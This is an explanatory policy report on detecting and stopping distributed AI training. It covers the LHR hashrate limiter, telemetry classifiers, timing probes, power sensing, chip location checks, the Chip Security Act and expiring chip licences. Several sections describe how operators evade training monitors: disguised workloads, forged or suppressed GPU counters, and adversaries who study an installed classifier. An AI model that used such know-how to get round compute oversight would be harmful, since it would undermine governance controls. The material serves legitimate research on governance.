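Nvidia never applied the limit to cards that people already owned. In May 2021, Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that it covered newly manufactured cards and "not … cards already purchased". Smith and Cutress had given the practical reason in February, which was that miners could keep using their existing drivers even if Nvidia added the limiter to future ones.

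Nvidia might be able to add monitoring to existing cards by publishing a driver, but an owner who keeps an old driver also keeps the firmware that came with it. To prevent this, the card must reject old drivers, as the revised cards did. They did this through the card BIOS, which stays on the card until somebody rewrites it.

Owners have usually decided whether to rewrite a card's firmware. In 2021 people with existing RTX 30 cards had to install a new card BIOS to get Resizable BAR, a feature that gives the computer's processor fuller access to the card's memory, Wccftech reported. An update that monitors or slows the card, by contrast, has no benefit for its owner, and a company that imposed one on a product it had sold at full speed could expect complaints and perhaps lawsuits. Even with new cards, Nvidia was careful to have its partners print the LHR label on the box.

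Nvidia removed the limiter in 2022 much more smoothly than it had introduced it. One ordinary driver lifted it from cards already in use, because owners were happy to install the driver, which also made some games considerably faster. Nvidia did not mention the removal in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). A restriction could reach many gamers in the same way, bundled with improvements they want, but it would be less likely to reach someone who keeps a card for training and doesn't need the latest game driver.

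Nvidia moved most of its shipments of new cards to limited models within about six months of the first announcement. A government could probably get similar speed from a willing manufacturer, but the change would not cover cards already sold. The RTX 3080 had been on sale for eight months when its limited version appeared. The RTX 3060 was limited from its first day, but the faulty driver continued to work on early cards. Some data-centre chips may be easier to update. Petrie (2024) argues in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* that firmware could add expiring licences to chips that already block old firmware.

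### Why training is harder to single out

Ethereum miners had to run one fixed algorithm, because the network would reject the result of any other and they would earn nothing. AI developers, by contrast, choose a model's design, size, number format and optimiser, and they change these constantly for ordinary engineering reasons. A detector written for one year's models might not recognise the next year's.

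Training also shares most of its arithmetic with inference, the ordinary use of a finished model. Both consist largely of matrix multiplications, and the forward pass of a training step is much the same computation as inference. Games use inference too. Nvidia's DLSS, which Wuebbling lists among the attractions of the RTX 3060, uses AI to sharpen the image, so a limiter that reacted to all matrix multiplication would slow down the games people bought the card to play.

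Even within inference, reading a prompt and writing an answer load a chip differently. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) simulated an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, with different parts of its memory system restricted. Cutting the L2 cache, a store of fast memory shared across the chip, to an eighth of its capacity slowed reading by up to 80% but had almost no effect on writing. Making the same cache eight times slower to respond slowed writing by 80% and barely affected reading. A limiter designed around one of these phases could therefore miss the other.

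Ma and colleagues are concerned with AI systems that misbehave while running, and they leave detection to other researchers. Their results on slowing are promising. The circuits would be tiny, take effect in well under a millisecond, and have no interface that software could reach, which is a real improvement on a limiter in a driver. So far they exist only in simulation. They would also have to be built into new chips, so they could not slow cards already sold.

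A limit on training would need to slow cards more than Nvidia's did. Halving a miner's income might make mining unattractive, but a swarm of 1,000 cards at half speed still does the work of 500. Its organisers could recruit more volunteers or wait longer to compensate.

### What a law would change

The failure of LHR is weaker evidence against a legal limit than it first appears, because Nvidia's limiter was only a sales policy. No law required owners to keep it, nobody inspected their cards, and removing it carried no penalty of the kind a training rule might impose. NiceHash could advertise its software openly, and TechRadar's *Nvidia's anti-cryptomining GPUs have finally been 100% unlocked* quotes NiceHash's promise of higher profits. A government could make it an offence to distribute such software, which would at least deter established companies from doing so. It could also oblige Nvidia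 to keep repairing the limiter, which the company had little reason to do once Ethereum mining had ended.

Miners also had a stronger incentive to remove a limit. They earned money every day, whereas a volunteer in a training swarm may earn little or nothing and might not bother. Even if most volunteers wouldn't bother, one skilled programmer can supply a workaround to everyone else. Inspection would also be difficult, because consumer cards can't prove remotely which firmware they run. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* warns that even on data-centre hardware, someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's own counters.

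US export controls have since given Nvidia a legal reason to limit consumer cards. SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China* explains that Nvidia launched the RTX 5090D for China in early 2025 with lower AI throughput than the standard card to comply with US rules. Before the launch, Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* relayed an unconfirmed forum report that the card's driver cut performance within three seconds of detecting mining or AI inference, though apparently not generative AI. Jon Peddie Research reports that Nvidia locked the AI throughput of the next version, the RTX 5090 D v2, in firmware, and that China then blocked its import. The US rules govern what Nvidia may ship to China, which gives the company a strong reason to build in the limit, but they don't provide for anyone to check the card after a gamer takes it home.

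## Recognising training from GPU readings

Training is harder to single out than Ethereum mining, but researchers have tried to recognise it from ordinary readings such as power draw and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes the most thorough test so far, in which a program recognised training with 98.2% accuracy. The program needs only seconds of data, whereas Shavit's inspections might not find a run until a month after it ended. But the result holds only if nobody can forge the readings, and even with genuine readings the error rate is too high to find a swarm among millions of home computers.

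### Why training leaves a physical trace

Running a finished model takes only forward passes. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation. The usual estimate for training is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, with 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. For the same number of tokens, training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference. Rahman and Tajdari call this a fundamental constraint, since a developer cannot update the weights without the extra computation.

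A monitor can't apply this ratio directly, because it has no count of the tokens the chip has processed. A card at full power looks equally busy in both cases. Rahman and Tajdari also tested a simple rule based on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Of the 286 non-training set-ups they ran on an H100, 101 (35%) fell within the range typical of training. Some language models had almost exactly the same intensity when reading a prompt as when training.

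Changes in the readings over time are more useful evidence. A training run repeats the same cycle of forward pass, backward pass and weight update, and its memory use typically levels off soon after the start. The load on an inference server depends more on the timing and length of users' requests. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, sampled the current to an Nvidia H200 GPU 10 million times a second and found the weight update especially recognisable.

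### Nine readings and 1,404 runs

Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings once a second: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the card's connection to the computer. Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides these readings through a standard software library, and collecting them does not measurably slow the chip. An earlier system that monitored in more detail, using one of Nvidia's debugging tools, increased running time by 1,200% to 5,300%.

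The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the data-centre B200.

| Kind of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image classifiers, language models of up to 70 billion parameters |
| Disguised training | 421 | 20 families of disguise |
| Inference | 352 | Language models, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other work | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, idle cards |

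The program divides the readings into 30-second windows and calculates 166 numbers for each, including averages, variation, and how strongly a signal repeats after a few seconds. It then runs a random forest of 400 decision trees on these numbers. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to them, and the program combines the trees' results into a probability that the card is training.

Rahman and Tajdari tested the program on runs they had not used to build it. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other windows as training (its false-positive rate). Accuracy was nearly the same with 5-second windows, at 98.15%, so a monitor could raise an alarm almost at once.

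The program also worked on unfamiliar chips. The researchers left out each of nine GPU models in turn, built the program with data from the other eight, and tested it on undisguised work on the one left out. Accuracy was above 99% for the B200 and 100% for the rest. When they used data from only one consumer card, accuracy often fell below 50% on data-centre chips. A regulator would therefore need samples from many models, which should be easy to collect.

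*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, took a different approach to power readings from a single GPU. Its program learned only the pattern produced by training Llama, Meta's family of language models, and measured how far other recordings were from it. Training runs of Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, were close to that pattern. Inference and the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier, were both further away. BERT, an older kind of language model that learns by filling in missing words, was near the boundary. Such a program could help a developer confirm that a declared run is language-model training. It is less suitable for finding all training, because it classifies the training of an unfamiliar kind of model as something else.

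Both studies leave out much of what a swarm would involve. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one machine, so none of their runs exchanged updates over the internet. Their runs totalled about 117 GPU-hours and averaged five minutes each, while a large training run lasts weeks. Their non-training workloads included rendering and video processing but not gaming, which is what most people buy gaming cards for.

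### Detection when the operator tries to hide

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new ways to disguise training, measured how often these got past their own program, and rebuilt the program with the new examples. To simulate a disguise that a regulator had never seen, they left one family of disguises out of the data and tested the program on it.

| Test | Share of training detected |
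|---|---|
| Disguises already in the program's data | 100% |
| New disguises, several GPUs in one machine | 99.6–100% |
| New disguises, one GPU, average | 93.8% |
| New disguises by an adversary who knows the classifier | 43–87% |

The rates for several GPUs are high partly because the traffic between them gives the program more to recognise. A volunteer with one gaming card produces no such traffic, so the single-GPU figures show better what to expect from a swarm of home computers.

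In the hardest test, the adversary had full access to the previous round's classifier and escaped detection up to 94% of the time before the researchers rebuilt the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari describe this as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. That description seems reasonable for a cloud company, which can keep the classifier on its own servers. But anyone could study a program installed on millions of home computers, so the lowest detection rates could become normal.

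Disguising training also slows it down. Kimpson, Baker and Graham, who studied detection from a data centre's power supply, report that four disguises tested by Gargiulo and Kulp reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. A swarm that lost half its speed would need twice as many cards or twice as much time. This is a serious drawback for a company racing to finish a frontier model, but volunteers with no deadline might accept it.

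### Keeping the readings honest

All these detection rates assume that the monitor receives the chip's real readings. Rahman and Tajdari set three conditions for this:

1. The monitoring program must read the counters through a path that the owner cannot alter.
2. A key in the hardware must sign the readings on their way to the regulator, with safeguards against someone sending old readings again.
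3. The device must attest that it is running the approved monitoring software, including the approved classifier.

Software that the owner controls can't enforce these conditions, so the researchers call for new hardware guarantees, such as a protected area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware. Proposals for tamper-resistant processors have the same aim. Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a funding page for follow-up work, acknowledges that weaknesses in Nvidia's software and the operating system could let someone insert false readings. The project would use physical sensors instead.

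Cloud companies could use the classifier on existing chips because they control the host and can read the counters themselves, while a tenant who rents a GPU controls only the programs inside the rented machine. This would help to detect a run divided among several providers if each company could recognise training on its own hardware and was willing to share the results. A person who owns a card controls the whole computer, and none of the three conditions is guaranteed in that case.

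### Four probes that trust neither the computer nor the chip

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues assumed in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that an adversary might control both the computer and the GPU. They gave the GPU timed tasks instead of relying on its own readings. A remote challenger sends a task containing fresh random numbers, checks the answer and records how long it took. If the GPU is busy with other work, the answer comes late.

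| Probe | Task | What delays the answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Find an input whose hash falls below a target | Other work that uses the processor and memory | High power use and many samples |
| Sequential delay function | Perform a long chain of calculations in order | Work on the general-purpose cores | Continuous computation |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply two large random matrices | Work on the cores that AI models use most | High power use |
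| Memory-residency test | Hash a block of random data stored on the GPU | A model that pushes the block out of memory | Most of the GPU's memory |

The hash puzzle resembles cryptocurrency mining. If each guess has probability p of success, the GPU needs 1/p guesses on average, but a single late answer may be due to chance, so the challenger has to average many response times. On an Nvidia T4, an older data-centre chip, a language model using about 2 gigabytes of memory delayed the answers moderately, and one using about 9 gigabytes delayed them more.

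A sequential delay function gives steadier times. The GPU repeatedly squares a large number, each time keeping the remainder after dividing by another number. Each step needs the previous result, so extra cores cannot speed up a chain of steps. The researchers ran up to 256 chains in parallel on the T4. The time grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, which made delays caused by other work easier to notice.

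For the matrix probe, they used an H100 and matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. Over 90% of the arithmetic in language models involves matrix multiplication, so this probe competes directly with them for the same specialised cores. The challenger does not have to repeat the multiplication to check it. If the GPU claims that A × B = C, the challenger picks a random list of numbers v and tests whether

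A × (B × v) = C × v

One such test catches a wrong answer at least half the time. The researchers used five, which together have at most a 1 in 32 chance of missing an error and take roughly 2,000 times less arithmetic than the original multiplication.

The memory test fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. At unpredictable moments, the challenger asks for a hash that requires the GPU to read this data in a random order. If the data has moved to the computer's main memory, the GPU must fetch it over a slower connection. This added more than 350 milliseconds to the response time, enough to distinguish the two cases easily. A model with 72 billion parameters did not fit beside the data and pushed some of it out, which visibly delayed the answer.

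Monfared and colleagues also measured the probes' overhead over ten minutes while a language model was running. The three probes that compute continuously increased power use and slowed the model's output. The memory test hardly affected either, because it ran only at random intervals, but it left much less memory for the owner's work, so in practice it limits large models as well as providing a measurement. The 60-gigabyte version would not fit on an RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes. A continuous probe that added 50 watts to each of 100 million cards would use 5 gigawatts in total, about 50 times the 100 megawatts of a very large training run in 2025.

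None of the probes can prove that a GPU is training. In the tests with language models, the competing work was inference, and a demanding game might also cause delays. The researchers set no formal alarm thresholds and did not measure false-positive or false-negative rates. They describe the probes as statistical indicators, not cryptographic proof of what a chip has computed. The probes could still help check a declaration that a chip is idle or is not holding a large model.

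### Measuring power from outside

An external power sensor avoids the need to trust the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp placed a probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) continues research on such measurements. A probe on every card would be difficult to install and protect, even in a data centre.

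*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined whether a single power meter for a whole facility could detect training. When many GPUs train together, they alternate between computing and waiting to exchange data, often about once a second, and power use rises and falls with this cycle. In simulations, the paper's method followed the cycle even when its speed drifted, and detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

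These results have not yet been confirmed at a real facility, and they do not apply to a home. A single GPU has no other chips to wait for, so its power use stays much steadier. On one A100 drawing about 370 watts, the training cycle changed the load by only a few watts. A household electricity meter also records the heating, the oven and everything else in the home. In a swarm, the method works better on a node with many closely connected GPUs than on a volunteer's single card.

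### False alarms among 100 million cards

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when the target activity is rare. Suppose 100 million consumer cards report their readings and 1,000 of them belong to a swarm. At the rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, the classifier would flag about 989 of the 1,000. It would also flag 3.06% of the other 99,999,000 cards, or about 3.06 million.

The chance that a flagged card belongs to the swarm is

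P = rq / (rq + f(1 − q))

where r is the recall (0.989), f is the false-positive rate (0.0306) and q is the share of cards in the swarm (0.00001). The result is about 0.03%, or one flagged card in 3,100. In the experiment itself, more than 97% of alarms were correct, because most of the runs were training.

Inspecting the flagged cards would be impractical. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, checking 3.06 million cards would take about 3,060 inspectors a full year, and home visits would probably take longer than checks in a data centre. The false-positive rate also applies to each 30-second window, so a card that was on all day would produce 2,880 windows and, at the published rate, about 88 false alarms. The real number could be higher or lower, since many cards are off or idle for most of the day and the classifier's error rate on games is unknown.

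A regulator could require a higher probability before raising an alarm. To reduce false alarms to 1,000 among 100 million cards, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 3.06% to 0.001%, and the stricter setting would miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari's 26,496 windows are too few to show whether such a rate is possible. Even if none had come from training and the classifier had made no mistakes, the result would only support a rate below about 0.011% with 95% confidence, which would still allow about 11,000 false alarms.

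False alarms are a much smaller problem in a known data centre. Among 10,000 chips declared for inference, the published rate would give about 306 false alarms at any one time. A large hidden run there would make many neighbouring chips appear to be training at once, and the operator is available to answer questions.

### Repeated readings and a second signal

A regulator could wait until several windows in a row look like training. If errors were independent, false alarms would fall very quickly.

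| Consecutive windows required | Swarm cards flagged | Other cards flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 989 | 3,060,000 |
| 2 | 978 | 93,600 |
| 3 | 967 | 2,870 |
| 4 | 957 | 88 |
| 5 | 946 | 3 |

Checking five windows takes only two and a half minutes, but repetition is unlikely to solve the problem because errors on the same card are unlikely to be independent. A program that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next. If one ordinary card in 1,000 ran something that the classifier consistently mistook for training, about 100,000 cards would remain wrongly flagged however many windows the regulator required.

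Kimpson and colleagues use a more careful way to combine readings. They compare each five-minute window with 5,000 simulated windows in which inference replaces the main training run, and calculate p, roughly the share that look at least as much like training. They convert this into a score,

e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiply the scores from successive windows. Without hidden training, the average score is no more than about 1, so the product rarely becomes large. The method raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000, which should limit the chance of a false alarm to 0.1% however long the monitoring lasts. In their simulations, this detected 87% of runs within a day even under the most effective disguise they found, and that disguise raised the computation needed for training by 93% in a small experiment.

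A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would still mean wrongly flagging about 100,000 of 100 million homes. Raising the limit on the product to 100,000 would reduce this to about 1,000 but slow detection. The guarantee again depends on independent errors and an accurate description of normal use. Kimpson and colleagues warn that false alarms in a real facility could be correlated. They also note that bulk inference, other repetitive programs and a card's power management can produce a cycle similar to that of training.

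A second source of evidence may help more than further readings from the same card. Rahman and Tajdari tried a smart plug on a desktop computer with an RTX 5080. During ordinary work, the power at the wall rose by about 0.97 watts for each watt the card reported, so a plug could expose some false readings. The plug also detected extra power use elsewhere in the computer during some disguised runs. But the regulator would have to put a plug in every home and stop the owner from moving or altering it.

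Internet traffic is another possible signal, because the nodes of a swarm must exchange updates. If a traffic check correctly flagged 90% of swarm nodes and wrongly flagged one ordinary home in 1,000, requiring both signals would leave about 890 swarm cards and 3,060 others, so more than one flagged card in five would belong to the swarm. These traffic rates are invented, and the calculation again assumes independent errors. The errors may not be independent, because someone who lawfully renders video may both use the GPU heavily and upload large files.

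### Training that breaks no rule

Even a perfect classifier would only establish that a card was training. Students, researchers and hobbyists also train models on their own hardware. If one card owner in 1,000 were doing so at a given moment, the classifier would flag about 100,000 of their cards along with the 1,000 swarm cards, and only 1% of the alarms would concern the swarm. The swarm might also be lawful.

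Where a compute threshold applies, *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* proposes estimating a run's total compute from physical measurements of GPUs instead of from developers' reports. That could be useful in a data centre, but a regulator could infer little about the size of a swarm from a single card's total. It would first have to work out which cards were training the same model, and the nine readings don't identify the model.

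In distributed reinforcement learning, some nodes contribute to training by generating text, and an accurate classifier would label their work as inference. Ansari expects the distinction between training and inference to become less reliable more generally, as developers use more computation to run models and the two kinds of work grow more similar. A rule that restricted training but allowed unlimited inference would then miss a growing part of AI development.

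### The privacy cost of reporting from homes

Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as privacy-preserving because they contain no weights, training data or settings. This is an advantage for a cloud company whose customers have trade secrets. On a home computer, the readings would show when somebody was using it and how hard it was working. The classifier works because such readings differ between activities, so a similar program might distinguish gaming from video editing or an idle machine. Months of readings could give a fairly detailed record of a person's routine.

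The amount of data would also be large. Nine readings a second come to 777,600 per card per day. At 4 bytes each, 100 million cards would send about 311 terabytes a day, nearly all of it about people who have nothing to do with a swarm.

Pressure to reduce false alarms could lead a regulator to collect more revealing measurements. *RouteScan* (2026) used a profiling tool that records much more than the nine basic readings to study a language model that sends different words to different parts of its network. In a preliminary test, one analysis distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an F1 score of 0.892 (the score combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), but a second found substantial overlap between the two groups. Detailed chip measurements might therefore reveal something about what a user asked even when nobody collects the text.

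Removing names from the reports might not make them anonymous. Over six hours at full load on an RTX 5090, results from Alpay and Alpay's memory-timing test typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles. A regulator could therefore use the test to link reports from the same card.

Each computer could instead classify its own readings and send only an alarm, so most of the record would stay on the computer. Each would then need a copy of the classifier, which the computer's owner could study unless new hardware kept it secret. Keeping the classifier on a central server would protect it better, but every computer would have to send its readings to that server.

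## Location checks, expiring licences and remote shut-off

A chip's location reveals much less about its owner than months of power readings do, and US law may soon require exporters to check it. The Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling AI chips to China, would make companies verify that exported chips have not gone anywhere prohibited. These checks would not measure what a chip computes or stop it from working. Expiring licences and rule-enforcing processors could do both, so they might serve as takedown tools, but they are still at the design stage.

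### What the Chip Security Act requires

The bill covers high-performance AI chips in two US export-control classes, 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. These classes depend on a chip's performance, so they mainly contain data-centre chips but may include the fastest gaming cards. The duty applies to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, so it doesn't cover a chip that an American buys and uses in the country.

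In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic on-site audits, and Commerce decides which kinds to accept. Reports that the bill mandates location tracking are therefore overstated, since Commerce could accept audits instead.

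| Step | May 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

If the March text became law in December 2026, basic checks could start as late as December 2027 and stronger ones in late 2030. The text also allows but does not require Commerce to record the location and user of every exported chip, which would create a partial chip registry.

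Under the bill's 2025 text, quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, nobody may read the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch disables a chip remotely, and geofencing stops it from working outside a permitted area. The clause stops officials from demanding a kill switch under this Act, but a chipmaker could still add one voluntarily and Congress could still require one in another law. The Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, goes further than the clause when it concludes that the Act forbids both mechanisms. ZDNet Korea describes the March version as requiring neither tracking technology nor remote shut-off.

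The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the last lawmaker who could have blocked it from the final package agreed to it on 3 December and that the text had changed little. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century.

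### The industry's objections and Nvidia's own software

In July 2025, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a feasibility review before any legislation, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In March 2026 the association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in an interview relayed by Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, recalled Nvidia's own representatives telling him "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

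In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software for data centres, later called Fleet Intelligence. Customers can choose to install a small program on their servers that sends readings such as power use, utilisation and memory bandwidth to an online dashboard. The program is read-only, so it cannot change a chip's settings. Nvidia also said in the announcement that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Wccftech reported that the software could show which country a chip was in.

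Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November 2026, within a year of offering Fleet Intelligence as an optional tool, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. The tool already monitored more than 100,000 GPUs, equivalent to under 3% of the nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023 by the estimate Baker and colleagues cite. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the software supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, with attestation only on the last two, and that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement.

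Nvidia's new policy is strong evidence that location checks are feasible for customers who cooperate. It is weaker evidence that they would work against owners who try to deceive them, because Nvidia has published no results for such cases. Some secure data centres have no outside connection, so their chips could not respond to a remote check. The Action Fund replies that the bill allows on-site audits and certificates from the companies that control such sites.

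The commercial objection is harder to judge, because nobody can test either side's predictions until a mandate takes effect. Industry executives predict that compulsory tracking would discourage exports, and trade groups say it would drive customers to Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Supporters expect exports to grow, because the United States could safely sell more chips to countries where the risk of smuggling now limits sales. One reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that it would gladly adopt Nvidia's tool if this helped those customers get approval for chips.

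### How a delay proves a distance

The cheapest remote check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with the secret key it uses for attestation, and the landmark measures how long the exchange takes. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a round trip of t milliseconds puts the chip within

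d = 300 × t / 2 kilometres

A 10-millisecond round trip proves that the chip is within 1,500 km of the landmark. Suppose a buyer has declared that a chip is in Malaysia, and a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives the chip's reply in 10 milliseconds. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is roughly 1,900 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 12.5 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be in China.

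The calculation gives a maximum distance, and the true distance is usually much shorter. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 km per millisecond, which is slower than light in a vacuum, cables rarely follow a straight line, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the radius. A chip 600 km away might well take 10 milliseconds to answer, which would give a radius of 1,500 km. An owner can make the chip look farther away by slowing the reply, but cannot make it look nearer as long as the secret key stays inside the chip. This is the main advantage over satellite positioning, which is more precise but easier to fake and does not work well inside data centres.

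Several landmarks in different directions narrow the area, because the chip must lie within all their circles at once. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the resulting accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The Action Fund gives about 50 miles, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60. Any of these would usually be accurate enough to identify the right country, except near borders, but not the building. A circle with a radius of 20 miles covers about twice the area of Greater London, and one with a radius of 60 miles covers nearly the area of Belgium.

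The system would be cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports a higher IAPS estimate for worldwide coverage, which would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A trial on H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, so the lower figure may be realistic where suitable servers exist. Even the higher figure is far less than the value of the chips smuggled to China in 2024, which an estimate cited by the Action Fund puts at $5 billion to $7 billion.

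The chips would need no new hardware. James Petrie, a chip security researcher and former Intel firmware engineer, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update. IAPS thinks a full system could be ready in as little as six months.

### What location reveals about a swarm

A swarm whose chips are all in their approved places would pass every location check. The checks do not show what a chip is computing or which other chips it is working with. They also do not identify the user, who may be renting the chip from another country. The Commerce Department addressed this last gap separately in November 2026, with rules on remote access that respond to Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

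Location is more useful for attribution. If other evidence links a chip to an unauthorised run, an authority can use the chip's approximate position to decide which country's police and courts to approach. Inspectors can start with chips that respond from the wrong country or stop responding. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using delay checks as a cheap first alarm that triggers a video inspection or a visit, but warns that they reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. For Shavit's random inspections, regular location checks could reduce the number of chips that an inspector fails to find at the listed address.

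Fleet Intelligence could in principle do more, because it collects location along with several of the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to recognise training. Unlike a single cloud company, Nvidia would see chips at many neoclouds and could look for similar patterns at several of them on the same dates. That would help detect a training run divided among rented machines. However, the software runs on computers that customers control, so it does not meet Rahman and Tajdari's conditions for trustworthy readings. Nvidia presents it as a tool for maintenance and export compliance, not for detecting training.

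Delay checks would still not cover home computers, because consumer cards cannot produce the signed reply that the checks depend on. A landmark could time a reply from a home internet connection, but this would not show which card had replied or whether there was a card at all.

### Licences that expire

Foster has also pointed out that the Chip Security Act could help to find a diverted chip but could not disable it. He plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 under which an advanced chip would need a valid licence before it could connect. This resembles the offline licence, a time-limited cryptographic permission that a chip needs to keep working at full capacity. RAND researchers examined offline licences in 2024 as an addition to export controls, and Petrie has proposed ways to build them.

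The licence is a short digital file. In the version of Petrie's design that Ansari describes, small security circuits inside the chip check it and keep count of how much work it still permits. A renewal could go as follows:

1. The chip generates a fresh random number.
2. The owner sends the number and the chip's identity to the licensing body.
3. The body signs a licence that includes the number and an allowance of computation.
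4. The chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its silicon. The random number prevents the owner from using an old licence twice.
5. The allowance falls as the chip works. When it runs out, the security circuits block parts of the chip that it needs to function.

The chip checks the licence entirely by itself, so it needs no permanent internet connection. The owner can bring the licence in on a memory stick, which would suit secure data centres that cannot respond to location checks.

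Each of Petrie's circuits needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Spreading 10,000 of them across a chip, so that the mechanism doesn't depend on any single one, would take at most 400 million transistors, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

An authority could stop a swarm by refusing to renew its licences, and the length of the licences would determine how quickly this worked. Suppose each licence lasts L days and the chips' expiry dates are spread evenly. After t days without renewals, the share of chips still running is 1 − t/L. The average chip stops after L/2 days and the last after L days. With 30-day licences, chips would stop after 15 days on average and 30 at most.

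| Licence length | Average chip stops after | Last chip stops after | Renewals per day for 100,000 chips | Work a swarm of 1,000 H100s can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 100,000 | 0.3 runs |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 14,300 | 2 runs |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 3,300 | 9 runs |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 1,100 | 26 runs |

The last column is in units of the earlier example's 10-billion-parameter run, which takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. It assumes that each H100 sustains 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, 1,000 H100s complete the run in under two days, when 30-day licences have stopped fewer than 6% of them. Monthly licences would therefore be useless against small models trained on many chips. They would work much better against a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold. That run would take the same swarm about 290 days, and the organisers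 could complete only about 5% of it after the refusal.

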